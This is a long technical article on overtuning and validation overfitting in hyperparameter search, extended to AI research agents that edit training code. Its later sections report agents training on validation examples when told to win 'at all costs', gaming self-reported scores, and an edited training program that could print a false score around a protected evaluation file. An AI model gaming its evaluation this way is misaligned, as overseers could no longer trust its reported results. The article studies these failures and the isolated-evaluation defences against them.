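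expected best score = true accuracy + √(1 − ρ) · m · s

If the correlation ρ is 0.75, √(1 − ρ) is 0.5, so the optimism falls from 2.8 points to 1.4 and the expected best score falls from 87.8% to 86.4%.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much a search can gain from luck. In each run they trained 30 random configurations, chose one by its validation score and one by its test score, and compared the two on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight architectures on each of five tasks, training 36,000 models in total. On CIFAR-10, choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points. On MRPC, a small dataset for detecting paraphrases, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points.

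In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs the gain was exactly zero, nearly always because the same configuration scored best on both sets. On MRPC, which has smaller and noisier evaluation sets, this happened in only 13% of runs. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, and Fregonara and colleagues link the small gains to this finding. When thirty models are similar, a search over them has far fewer than thirty independent chances of finding one that scores well by luck.

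The order of the eight architectures also barely changed, and Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers could tune on the test set as long as they say so. That may be tolerable for a leaderboard where everybody tunes the same way with the same budget. It would not help the bank, which needs to know how many of its borrowers will default and has little use for a ranking. The experiments used random search with 30 trials, apart from one check with 100, so they don't show what would happen with a longer search that learns from its scores.

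### An optimistic score and a worse choice

In the example of the 100 equal configurations, the top score is nearly three points too high, but choosing that configuration does no harm because the others are no better. Suppose instead that one configuration has a true accuracy of 86% and the other 99 stay at 85%. The best configuration gets the top score only about 7% of the time if errors are independent, and about 25% of the time if their correlation is 0.75. The search will probably miss it, but the loss is only one point of accuracy. If it were ten points better, the search would almost always choose it.

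If all the validation scores are equally noisy, a longer search helps on average, because a configuration with a higher score is more likely to be the better one. Some searches still end up worse off because of luck. The average result can decline only if the search reaches configurations whose scores are more misleading than those of the configurations it tried earlier.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that searching longer can overfit the validation data. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each from a known distribution, which let them compute the true error of any model. On each dataset they fitted a kernel classifier, which labels a new point by its similarity to the training points. An optimiser adjusted the classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation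 error. This error fell throughout the search, but the true error, averaged over all 1,000 datasets, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. A classifier of the same kind with more data came close to the lowest error possible on this problem, so the model was adequate and the later steps were fitting the hyperparameters to chance patterns in the 64 points.

Cawley and Talbot trace the problem to the variance of the validation score. The expected squared error of any such score is the sum of a squared bias and a variance:

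E[(score − truth)²] = (average score − truth)² + variance of the score

When choosing a configuration, low variance in the validation scores matters at least as much as low bias, although textbooks tend to praise cross-validation for being nearly unbiased. A search still finds the right configuration if every score is three points too optimistic, but it may miss it if the scores are right on average and scatter widely.

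### Measuring overtuning

Cawley and Talbot had no measure for how much a search loses in this way. Schneider and colleagues supply one by following the incumbents, the successive configurations that held the best validation score. Consider a search with three of them:

| Incumbent | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Second | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.16 | 0.19 |

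Overtuning is the test error of the current incumbent minus the lowest test error of any incumbent so far. Here it is 0.19 − 0.18 = 0.01. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement over the first configuration that any incumbent reached on the test set:

relative overtuning = 0.01 / (0.21 − 0.18) = 1/3

The search achieved an improvement of 0.03 and then lost a third of it, so the ratio of loss to improvement is 1/3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the search lost the whole improvement. A ratio above 1 would mean that it ended with a worse model than it started with, which Schneider and colleagues call severe.

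Meta-overfitting is the gap between the current incumbent's test error and its validation error. The gap was 0.01 for the first two incumbents and 0.19 − 0.16 = 0.03 for the third. If the gap had stayed at 0.01, the third incumbent would have had a test error of 0.17, and the search would have shown no overtuning. A search can therefore have a large gap and still choose correctly, as long as the gap is about the same for every incumbent.

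Overtuning compares the final incumbent only with earlier incumbents. If the search also tried a configuration with a validation error of 0.18 and a test error of 0.17, that configuration would not count because it was never the incumbent. Schneider and colleagues use a separate measure, test regret, for the gap in test error between the final incumbent and the best configuration the search tried, which would be 0.02 here.

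None of these measures shows whether a search was worth running. A search with one trial cannot overtune. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a one-trial search has a test error of 0.35, while a ten-trial search ends at 0.22 after an earlier incumbent had reached 0.20. The longer search overtuned by 0.02 but is clearly better than the one-trial search.

### How often it happens

To find out how common overtuning is, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning results that recorded both validation and test performance: FCNet, LCBench, PD1, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo and reshuffling. The trials came from random search or from a fixed grid that they sampled at random.

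| Collection | What it covers | Configurations per run | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Small neural networks on 4 regression datasets | 62,208 | Almost none |
| LCBench | Neural networks on 35 classification datasets | 2,000 | Minimal |
| PD1 | Neural networks on 18 deep-learning tasks | At least 1,300 | Minimal |
| WDTB | Tree models and neural networks on 45 tabular datasets | About 400 | Strongest in classification scored by accuracy |
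| TabZilla | Many learners on 176 classification datasets | About 29 | Stronger with two classes than with several |
| TabRepo | Many learners on 175 tabular datasets | 30 to about 200 | In over half of runs, severe in over 15% |
| Reshuffling | 4 learners on 10 two-class datasets with 500 to 5,000 records | 500 | In over half of runs, severe in over 15% |

Across all the collections, about 60% of the runs showed no overtuning. In 70% of runs, the search lost less than a tenth of its gain, and in about 10% the overtuning was severe.

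These percentages leave out about 38.5% of all runs, in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration's test performance by more than 0.001. Relative overtuning divides by that improvement, so it becomes unstable or undefined when the improvement is close to zero. The omitted runs include some where tuning could improve little and others where the first configuration was the best incumbent, so any later change could only make the model worse. The true share of searches that end below their starting point could therefore be higher or lower than 10%. Noise in the test errors also makes overtuning look more common than it is, because overtuning cannot be negative and two incumbents of equal quality will often show a little of it by chance. The true share of runs without any overtuning is probably above 60%.

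The longest searches in the table had the least overtuning, so length alone cannot explain the differences between collections. This does not show that long searches are safe, because the collections also differ in their learners, datasets and performance measures. The contrast between two-class and multi-class tasks is consistent with theory. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that a test set is harder to overfit through repeated queries when there are more classes.

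The reshuffling collection, which Nagler and colleagues built in 2024, makes it possible to separate some of these influences. It combines three performance measures, four learners, three dataset sizes and four ways of splitting the data, with ten datasets and ten repetitions of each combination. That makes 14,400 random searches of 500 trials. Schneider and colleagues fitted one statistical model for the odds of any overtuning and another for its relative size in the runs that had some. Their coefficients translate into these multipliers:

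| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative size, where present |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Neural network instead of elastic net | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost instead of elastic net | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | × 5.0 | × 15 |
| 1,000 records instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 records instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
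| Five holdout splits instead of one | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one holdout | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |

The elastic net is a linear model with penalties on its weights, and CatBoost is another package for boosted trees. The three flexible learners overtuned much more often than the linear one, perhaps because their hyperparameters give the search more ways to fit chance patterns in the validation data. This would concern the bank because its boosted trees are flexible learners too, although it has 8,000 loans for training and validation, more data than any dataset in this experiment contained.

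ROC AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, and log loss penalises confident wrong probabilities. Tuning on either led to overtuning more often than tuning on accuracy did, but the overtuning was smaller. This is probably because accuracy is a coarse measure. With a holdout set of 100 records, a fifth of the smallest datasets, accuracy can take only 101 values. Many configurations therefore tie, so the best configuration so far is replaced less often, but each replacement relies on a rough comparison.

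The same model gives the most direct evidence on search length. Going from 100 trials to 250 raised the odds of overtuning by about 44%, and going to 500 added almost nothing. The way random search works explains much of this plateau, because overtuning can only change when the incumbent does, and the chance that the next random trial beats all t earlier ones is about 1/t. A random search averages 5.2 incumbents in its first 100 trials and only 1.6 more in the next 400.

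These are averages from an exploratory analysis that ignores interactions, such as the possibility that cross-validation helps boosted trees more than linear models. With hundreds of thousands of data points, even trivial effects are statistically significant, so each multiplier's size is more informative than its p-value.

### Bayesian optimisation against random search

Random search ignores earlier scores when choosing what to try next. A method that uses them could in principle overfit the validation data much faster. *The advantages of multiple classes* makes the general point that someone who uses each result to choose the next query can overfit a test set with relatively few queries. Bayesian optimisation works this way, since it concentrates its trials where earlier scores were good, including those that were good by luck.

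The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian tuners, SMAC and HEBO, over 250 trials scored by ROC AUC. The odds of some overtuning were 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC than with random search. Among runs with some overtuning, however, the relative amount was about a quarter lower with both Bayesian tuners. One possible explanation is that the surrogate model averages over neighbouring trials, which smooths out some of the luck in individual scores and steers the search towards regions that score well overall.

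HEBO also had slightly lower test regret than random search, and Schneider and colleagues take this as a sign that HEBO finds configurations that generalise better. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because test regret compares the final choice only with other configurations in the same search. A Bayesian search tends to try many similar configurations, so its regret would be small even if all of them were mediocre. The paper's appendix recommends comparing final test performance when two methods try different configurations.

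Schneider and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments on meta-overfitting. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) tuned models on 64 datasets and found that Bayesian optimisation produced a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search, but slightly better test performance. The gap also grew with the number of Bayesian trials. Fabris and Freitas (2019) had found no such relation on 17 datasets. A better model can have a larger gap, and the bank would benefit from such a model if it measured the error rate on a separate test set.

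### Why Kaggle competitions show so little of it

Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions in which contestants submit predictions as often as the rules allow and see their scores on a public part of the test set. Scores on a private part stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. This is much like thousands of people tuning their models on the same validation set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reusing data this way leads to significant overfitting.

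*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found little overfitting across 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In nearly all of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, which the study examined most closely, submissions that did better on the public part of the test data did correspondingly better on the private part. Among the top tenth of submissions, where luck should matter most, public and private scores differed by about one point in two of the four largest competitions. The public score was higher in one and lower in the other.

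The exceptions had unusual data. One competition had only 90 public test examples. Another had about 4,000 recordings, but they came from only seven people. In a third, the public and private examples came from different distributions, which is a problem of distribution shift rather than too much searching. A statistical test did find large gaps between public and private scores more often than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. But the test assumes each submission had its own random split, and with very large test sets it flags even tiny differences.

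These results are consistent with severe overtuning in 10% of tuning runs, for three reasons. The first is the amount of data. The accuracy competition with the most submissions had 249,344 public test examples, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. In the smallest setting of the reshuffling collection, a single holdout split leaves 100 validation records, and the standard error at the same accuracy is 3.6 points, about fifty times as large.

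The two studies also measured different things. Roelofs and colleagues measured the difference between public and private scores, which corresponds to meta-overfitting. They did not measure overtuning, which occurs when a contestant's earlier model would have done better on the private data than the one with the best public score.

Finally, Schneider and colleagues measure overtuning relative to what the search gained, while Roelofs and colleagues measure overfitting in absolute terms. If tuning reduces the test error from 0.200 to 0.198 and then lets it rise to 0.201, the overtuning is severe by the first measure, because the search lost more than it had gained. Yet the loss is only 0.3 percentage points, well within the "less than 1%" that Roelofs and colleagues give as the typical size of any overfitting they saw. Both results matter little to a user who has plenty of validation data or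 can accept a loss of half a point, but they do matter to someone who tunes boosted trees on 500 patient records. The contestants that Roelofs and colleagues studied were people with ordinary tools, whereas *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines the same question for AI research agents, which are language models that write and run machine-learning code in a loop.

### When the score belongs to another model

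A search can also go wrong when the validation score has hardly any noise, if the score measures something other than the model the user will get. The best-known case is DARTS, which minimises the validation loss of a large network that blends all the candidate operations, but then gives the user a smaller network with only the strongest ones.

In 2020 Zela and colleagues showed that, in several search spaces, the large network's validation loss kept falling while the networks extracted from it got worse. Many of the extracted networks consisted largely of skip connections, which have no weights to train. The failures coincided with regions where the validation loss curved sharply, so that even a small change in the mixture of operations changed the loss a lot. Extraction changes the mixture by a large amount. Zela and colleagues got better networks by stopping the search before the curvature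 rose, or by regularising the large network's weights more strongly.

In 2021, Wang and colleagues attributed more of the problem to the extraction step. They found that an operation's share in the mixture is a poor guide to how much the large network depends on it. When they instead removed operations one at a time and kept those whose removal reduced accuracy most, they recovered much better architectures, even from searches that had seemed to fail.

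A bigger validation set would not have prevented the problem, because the score was accurate for the large network. Researchers can expose the problem by extracting the architecture at several points during the search, training each version from scratch and comparing them. This requires several full training runs, and the reason for using DARTS is to avoid such runs.

### Which remedies work

The best-supported remedy for ordinary overtuning is a less noisy score. In the analysis by Schneider and colleagues, 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times cut the odds of overtuning by 38% compared with a single holdout split, and also reduced meta-overfitting and test regret. It needs 25 fits per trial instead of one. Plain 5-fold cross-validation cut the odds by 25% with five fits per trial, so it gives most of the benefit with a fifth of the computation. However, the comparison kept the number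 of trials at 500. With a fixed amount of computing time, a user would have to choose between 500 trials with one split and 20 trials with 25, and the analysis does not show which is better. Successive halving, with folds as the budget, would make this trade-off less severe.

Reshuffling draws a new random split for every trial instead of scoring all configurations on the same one, and it requires no extra model fits. In searches with a single holdout split and ROC AUC, it cut the odds of overtuning by 23% and improved the final choice, even though winning scores became more optimistic. The best-of-N calculation implies that reshuffling should do harm, because it replaces chance error shared by all configurations, which doesn't affect their ranking, with separate error for each. But a fixed split may favour a whole region of similar configurations by accident, and a search that keeps returning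 to that region gets the same misleading advantage each time. Drawing new splits prevents this repetition. Over all settings together, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common, so the case for it is limited to noisy single splits.

In 2022, Makarova and colleagues proposed stopping Bayesian optimisation early, once the largest improvement still plausible under the surrogate model is smaller than the noise in the incumbent's cross-validation score. This rule saves computing time but does not reliably produce better models. When Schneider and colleagues tested it with HEBO and 5-fold cross-validation, it cut the odds of overtuning by 42%, but the final model was worse on the test set nearly as often as it was better. A shorter search has fewer incumbents and so fewer chances to overtune, but it also has fewer chances to find a good configuration.

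Another idea is to hold back a separate selection set and use it at the end to compare the search's best few configurations. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Lévesque tried this with support vector machines on 118 datasets. It made the final models worse because it left less data for the search. Lévesque got better results by choosing the configuration that the surrogate predicted to be best, instead of the one with the best single score. This method uses evidence from neighbouring trials and needs no additional data.

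Nested cross-validation corrects the optimistic score but doesn't change how the configuration is chosen. Cawley and Talbot recommend it for estimating how well a tuned model will perform. The user divides the data into, say, five outer folds, runs the entire search on four of them with its own inner cross-validation, tests the winner on the fifth, and repeats this until each outer fold has served as the test. With 500 trials and five inner folds, that takes 12,500 fits instead of 2,500. Each of the five searches may choose a different configuration, so the result estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the search. The bank can avoid the optimistic score with less computation by using its 2,000 test loans. A hospital with 500 records could set aside only a small test set, which would give too noisy an estimate, so nested cross-validation suits it better because it uses every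 record for testing once.

The protection covers only choices made inside the outer loop. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that people also tune by hand, often without noticing. If an analyst at the bank fills in missing incomes first with the average and then with zero, and keeps whichever gives the better score, that is a search with two trials. Choosing columns or a way to treat outliers by comparing scores is also a search. If the analyst makes these choices using scores on all the data before starting a nested search, the test folds have already influenced them, and the final estimate will be too optimistic by an unknown amount.

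## What changes when an AI agent does the tuning?

An AI research agent automates the tuning that an analyst would otherwise do by hand. In each round, the language model reads the training code and the earlier results, writes a change, runs the training, and keeps the change if the score improves. The agent can try changes that nobody listed as hyperparameters. It can also fail in ways that a classical tuner can't, because the code it edits may include the code that computes the score.

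### How autoresearch works

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a small version of this loop called autoresearch. One file prepares the data and holds the evaluation function and the time limit, and the agent is not supposed to change it. A second file contains the whole training program for a small language model, and the agent may rewrite any part of it. A third file holds instructions in plain English, which a person writes and revises.

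Each trial trains a model for exactly five minutes and ends with a validation score in bits per byte. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, quotes Karpathy's announcement, which says the agent saves a new version of the training program whenever it finds settings with a lower validation loss. This is greedy hill climbing, because the search keeps only the best version so far and discards any change that does not improve on it.

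Training every model for the same five minutes makes very different changes comparable. A larger model takes longer per step, so it gets fewer steps. But the search then selects the best model for five minutes of training on that particular machine, and it rejects designs that learn slowly but would end up better with more time, much as successive halving does.

At the bank, a classical search would choose values for settings such as tree depth and learning rate. An agent could also add a column for the debt-to-income ratio, fill in missing incomes differently, or replace the boosted trees with a neural network. It can also take instructions that a classical tuner has no way to accept. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, prompted a code-editing agent to prefer small gains from deleting code to large gains from adding complexity. But that preference affects only what the agent proposes,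 because the program still picks the incumbent by its score.

### Agents against classical search

Ferreira and colleagues built their comparison of nine tuning methods on autoresearch. The methods were random search, TPE, SMAC, CMA-ES and five that use a language model. Eight tuned the same 14 hyperparameters, and the ninth was an agent that could rewrite the training program. The language models were two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (0.8 and 27 billion parameters) and, for some methods, also Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

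| Method | Language model | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, a hybrid with CMA-ES | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9763 |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9766 |
| Centaur | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9767 |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9814 |
| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 |
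| Random search | none | 0.9873 |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9873 |
| LLAMBO, original version | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9894 |
| Agent limited to the 14 hyperparameters | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9908 |

The code-editing agent beat random search but not the three adaptive classical methods. With Qwen, the agent was 0.0046 worse than TPE on average, but the standard deviation across its three runs was also 0.0046, so more seeds could easily change the size of that gap. With Gemini, the standard deviation was only 0.0004, which makes the shortfall more convincing. Ferreira and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 did not close the gap either.

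Running out of memory explains some of the ranking. The two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model in place of the surrogate, lost 64% and 59% of their trials this way, more than random search did. The code-editing agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 3%, so something other than memory limited its results. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, 87% to 94% of the agent's trials failed, nearly all because the edited program crashed for reasons unrelated to memory.

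The agent limited to 14 hyperparameters had a different problem. After some 340 trials, it had barely improved on its starting configuration, which scored about 0.991. Its proposals varied little, with an average standard deviation of 0.04 when each hyperparameter's range is scaled to run from 0 to 1, against about 0.3 for LLAMBO. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models have trouble keeping track of the state of a search over many trials. CMA-ES tracks that state with its mean and covariance matrix.

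Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of the trials the language model receives the algorithm's internal state and can override the proposed configuration. In one such trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and long-range attention throughout the network. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to short-range attention, which saves memory. The revised configuration performed better than any earlier one in the search.

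The margins are small, though. Centaur with the 0.8B model beat TPE by 0.0002, effectively a tie. Only the version with Claude Opus 4.6 had a clear lead, of 0.0029. In the one run for which Ferreira and colleagues give the counts, the language model supplied 88 of 275 trials and 6 of 24 new incumbents, so 7% of its trials produced a new incumbent, compared with 10% for CMA-ES. Its main contribution may have been consistency, since the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone to 0.0005 for Centaur with the 27B model. When the language model chose 80% of the trials, Centaur did worse than CMA-ES alone.

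All these figures are validation scores, which each search was minimising. The best-of-N effect therefore makes every method look better than it is, and the scores can't show whether any of them overtuned.

In a newer comparison, the agents did better than conventional tuning methods. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tuning tasks built from published research code, in areas including image recognition, forecasting and reinforcement learning. Each tuner was given the result of a baseline configuration and then had five trials, at about a tenth of the original training budget. A score of 0 means that the final trial matched the baseline, and a score of 1 means that it reached the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 0.31, while random search averaged −0.03, TPE −0.11 and a variant of BOHB 0.02.

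The rules favoured the agents. The score counts only the last trial, whereas tuning programs normally return the best one, so random search is in effect scored on a single random configuration. Five trials are also too few for TPE, whose group of good configurations would have only one member. The agents could also read the training logs and a description of the task, while the classical methods saw only configurations and scores. Huai and colleagues ran the commercial models only once, so Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 may be luck.

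The two comparisons are compatible if a language model's main advantage is prior knowledge of roughly what works, which helps most with five trials and matters less after a few hundred. An experiment by Huai and colleagues fits this explanation. When they hid the results of all trials after the baseline from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, its average score fell from 0.15 to 0.05, so feedback was useful. The model still beat all three classical methods, which means prior knowledge accounted for some of the gain.

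### Whether a cleverer search strategy helps

Some agents replace autoresearch's hill climbing with a tree of alternative solutions or an evolving population. To compare such strategies, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. Each agent attempted each of 18 research tasks three times, with 100 steps per attempt. The agents saw only validation scores, and at the end the framework ran the version with the best validation score on a hidden test set.

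The average test improvement, as a share of the range between the worst and best possible values, was 0.193 for the best tree-search agent and 0.192 for autoresearch. The other four agents ranged from 0.132 to 0.178. Autoresearch did best on tasks where many small edits improved the score, and stalled on tasks where few did. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts greedily and branches out once progress stops, and it reached 0.208. They designed it after seeing how the other agents behaved on the same 18 tasks, so its lead needs to be confirmed on new tasks.

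They also looked for agent behaviors that correlated with test improvement. Runs that beat the baseline earlier tended to finish higher (a rank correlation of −0.29 between the step of the first improvement and the final result). Runs that moved further from the original code did slightly better (0.12), as did those that explored in fewer directions (−0.14). Neither the number of distinct kinds of solution nor the number of tokens used was related to the result. An earlier, eight-task version of the benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), had found that more diverse exploration went with better results.

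These correlations are weak evidence for how to design an agent, because they pool runs from tasks of very different difficulty. On an easy task, any agent improves early and by a large amount, so the two would correlate even if early progress had no effect on total improvement. Zou and colleagues also tested twelve measures at the 5% level, so the two weaker results could be due to chance.

For reliability, the gap between validation and test improvement is more informative. The average gap ranged from 0.025 to 0.045 across agents, or roughly 13% to 30% of each agent's average test improvement. The gap is measured as an absolute value, so it includes runs in which the test improvement was larger. Still, an agent's validation gain is a rough estimate of its real gain, even when the agent has no access to the test data.

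### Why validation scores mislead agents

MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle competitions and awards medals based on where their submissions would have placed among the human entrants. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 22 of these competitions, with 24 hours for each attempt. Their best agent won a medal in 47.7% of attempts. The agents submitted the solution with the best validation score, but picking the one with the best test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method.

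The loss of 9 to 13 points is much larger than the losses from tuning on well-sized datasets in the previous section, though the figures measure different things. A medal is all or nothing, so a tiny difference in score can decide it. The best of many test scores is also partly due to luck, so no legitimate way of choosing could recover the full loss.

The agents also scored their own solutions. Each candidate solution was a program that ran its own five-fold cross-validation and printed the result, and a second language model read the score from the output. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, lists ways this setup can fail. An agent may game the score it reports, and a search that keeps reusing the validation data may overfit to them. The score may also be misleading because a bug inflated it, the output was misread or the split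 was lucky.

An agent at the bank could introduce such a bug by accident if it replaced each borrower's postcode with the default rate in that postcode, and computed the rates before setting the validation loans aside. The new column would then contain information about which validation loans defaulted. The validation score would jump, so the search would keep the change and carry it into every later version. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw evaluation bugs that produced perfect validation scores, after which no legitimate solution could replace the current best.

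Their remedy is to take scoring away from the agent. They split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the winner at the end. A separate program evaluates every candidate, and the agent sees the search score but not the labels used to compute it.

They tested this on 30 competitions with three seeds each, measuring the share of human entrants an agent would have beaten. When agents scored themselves, the average was 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so two more days of search gained nothing. With external scoring it was 71.8% and 76.0%, even though the agents had a fifth less data to train on. (The text of the paper gives somewhat smaller gains than these table values imply, 13.0 and 18.4 points.)

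Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the search had overfitted the data it used for scoring. If it had, choosing the winner by search score should have given increasingly worse test results than choosing it on the untouched 10%. The two methods did almost equally well, and test performance kept rising under both. Choosing by test score would have added only about four points.

This is good evidence that reuse of the validation data was not the main problem within 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to noise in the evaluation, but their experiment can't separate noise from other causes. The protocol fixed the split, moved the scoring code out of the agent's reach, hid the labels and added a separate set for the final choice, all at once, so lucky splits, bugs and gaming would all have become rarer.

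A fixed split is useful when an agent writes its own evaluation, because the agent can change that evaluation between candidates, which makes their scores no longer comparable. Schneider and colleagues found that new splits can help a search with a single holdout, but in their experiments the same evaluation code scored every trial.

### Compressing the agent's strategy

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tests for overfitting in another way, by checking whether a second agent can reproduce the first agent's result from a brief description, without seeing the validation data. The first agent may have seen hundreds of validation scores, but its final strategy might be only a short list of familiar choices. If the second agent succeeds, the result can't depend on many details of the validation data.

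The experiment used three instances of Claude Opus. An explorer searched for a good model using validation scores. A compressor read the record of the search and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A reproducer then trained its own model using the description and the training data, without the validation data or any of the explorer's code.

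The mathematics comes from counting. A description of at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens can take at most V^(B+1) forms, so the validation data can only ever have selected one of that many models. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n validation examples, the gap between the validation error and true error of the reproducer's model is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√( [ (B + 1) · ln V + ln(2/δ) ] / (2n) )

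With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 20 percentage points. With 50,000 examples it is still about 6. The guarantee is too loose to be useful by itself, so the evidence for the method is mostly experimental.

The test covered eight datasets, including census records, images and text. At 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had found a new best model, a reproducer given a 32-token description came within 5% of that model's score or beat it. Reproducers given an empty description only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions carried useful information. One language-model strategy could still be reproduced from a 16-token description but not from an 8-token one, which had no room for details such as the batch size.

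In a second experiment, the explorer received only one bit after each trial, indicating whether the new model had beaten the incumbent. On all eight datasets, these explorers did at least as well on fresh data as those given full scores. One-bit feedback also gives a tighter guarantee, because far fewer histories are possible. With at most 50 trials and 7 improvements, the validation data could lead the search to the seventh incumbent in only about 14 million ways. On the five classification tasks, the resulting 95% margins were between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, and the observed gaps were at most 1.9.

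The 5% tolerance makes the compression test coarse. For a model with 90% accuracy, it allows a loss of 4.5 points, much larger than most of the overtuning in the previous section. The validation sets also had at least 5,000 examples, so the results may not apply to a hospital with 500 records. The guarantee for compressed descriptions covers the reproducer's model rather than the explorer's, and it assumes that the language model did not memorise the validation data during its own training. The researchers consider such memorisation unlikely but could not rule it out.

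### When the agent can change the evaluation

A classical tuner can exploit a flaw in the score only if some configuration in its search space triggers that flaw. The bank's tuner can pick an unhelpful tree depth, but it can't move validation loans into the training set. An agent that edits code can, either by accident or because doing so gives the best score.

Autoresearch only partly separates the agent from the evaluation. The evaluation function is in the protected file, but the agent can rewrite the training program, which calls that function, prints the result and enforces the five-minute limit. An edit to the training program could therefore make it print a false score or train for longer without changing the protected file.

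The compression study tested what agents do when cheating is easy. The researchers gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, so that memorising gave a bigger advantage. The agents trained on the validation examples, often by mixing them into the training data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints, and at 6 of the other 64. Compression therefore caught every large case of cheating, with a false alarm rate of about 9%. Because the instructions invited cheating, the experiment does not measure how often agents cheat under ordinary instructions.

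The bank's safest arrangement would be to keep the validation and test loans on a machine that the agent can't reach, run the agent's finished models there, and send back only the validation score. This would stop the agent from training on those loans or rewriting the scoring code. The bank would also have to withhold information that it wouldn't have when deciding on a loan, such as later missed payments. If both the training and validation data included such information, even an isolated evaluation would reward the agent for using it.

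## Why can models with the same accuracy behave differently in use?

Two models with the same accuracy can give the same applicant different answers, and a change in conditions may ruin one without harming the other. This would be true even if the bank had unlimited validation loans and kept them out of the agent's reach, so that it could measure every model's accuracy exactly and no model would win the search by luck. Accuracy is an average over cases like those in the validation data. It measures how often a model's predictions are correct, but not what information the model relied on or how confident it was.

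### A shortcut that wins the search

Suppose a hospital wants a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign, and half of its photographs show malignant lesions. Model A uses the shape and colour of the lesion, which the disease changes. Model B uses the ink marks that doctors often draw around lesions that worry them. In the hospital's records, these marks and malignancy usually occur together. On the validation data, A is right 90% of the time and B is right 91% of the time, so the search selects B.

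The hospital then uses B to screen patients before a doctor examines them. Nobody has marked their skin with ink yet, so B classifies every lesion as benign. If half the lesions are again malignant, B's accuracy falls to 50%, while A's would have stayed at 90%. These numbers are invented, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a real skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink.

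More validation data of the same kind would not help. If the two models make independent mistakes, B gets the higher score about 86% of the time with 2,000 validation photographs, and practically always with 20,000. B really is the better model for photographs taken after a doctor's examination. If a share q of future photographs resembles the validation data and the rest have no ink, B's accuracy in percent is

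50 + 41q

This drops below A's 90% once more than about 2.4% of the photographs come without ink.

### When the data cannot separate two models

D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural. The most accurate model for the hospital's records has to use the ink, so any two well-trained models would share the fault. If B had also scored 90%, the validation data would give no reason to prefer either model, and some arbitrary detail of training would determine which one the hospital got. A pipeline that could return either model is underspecified.

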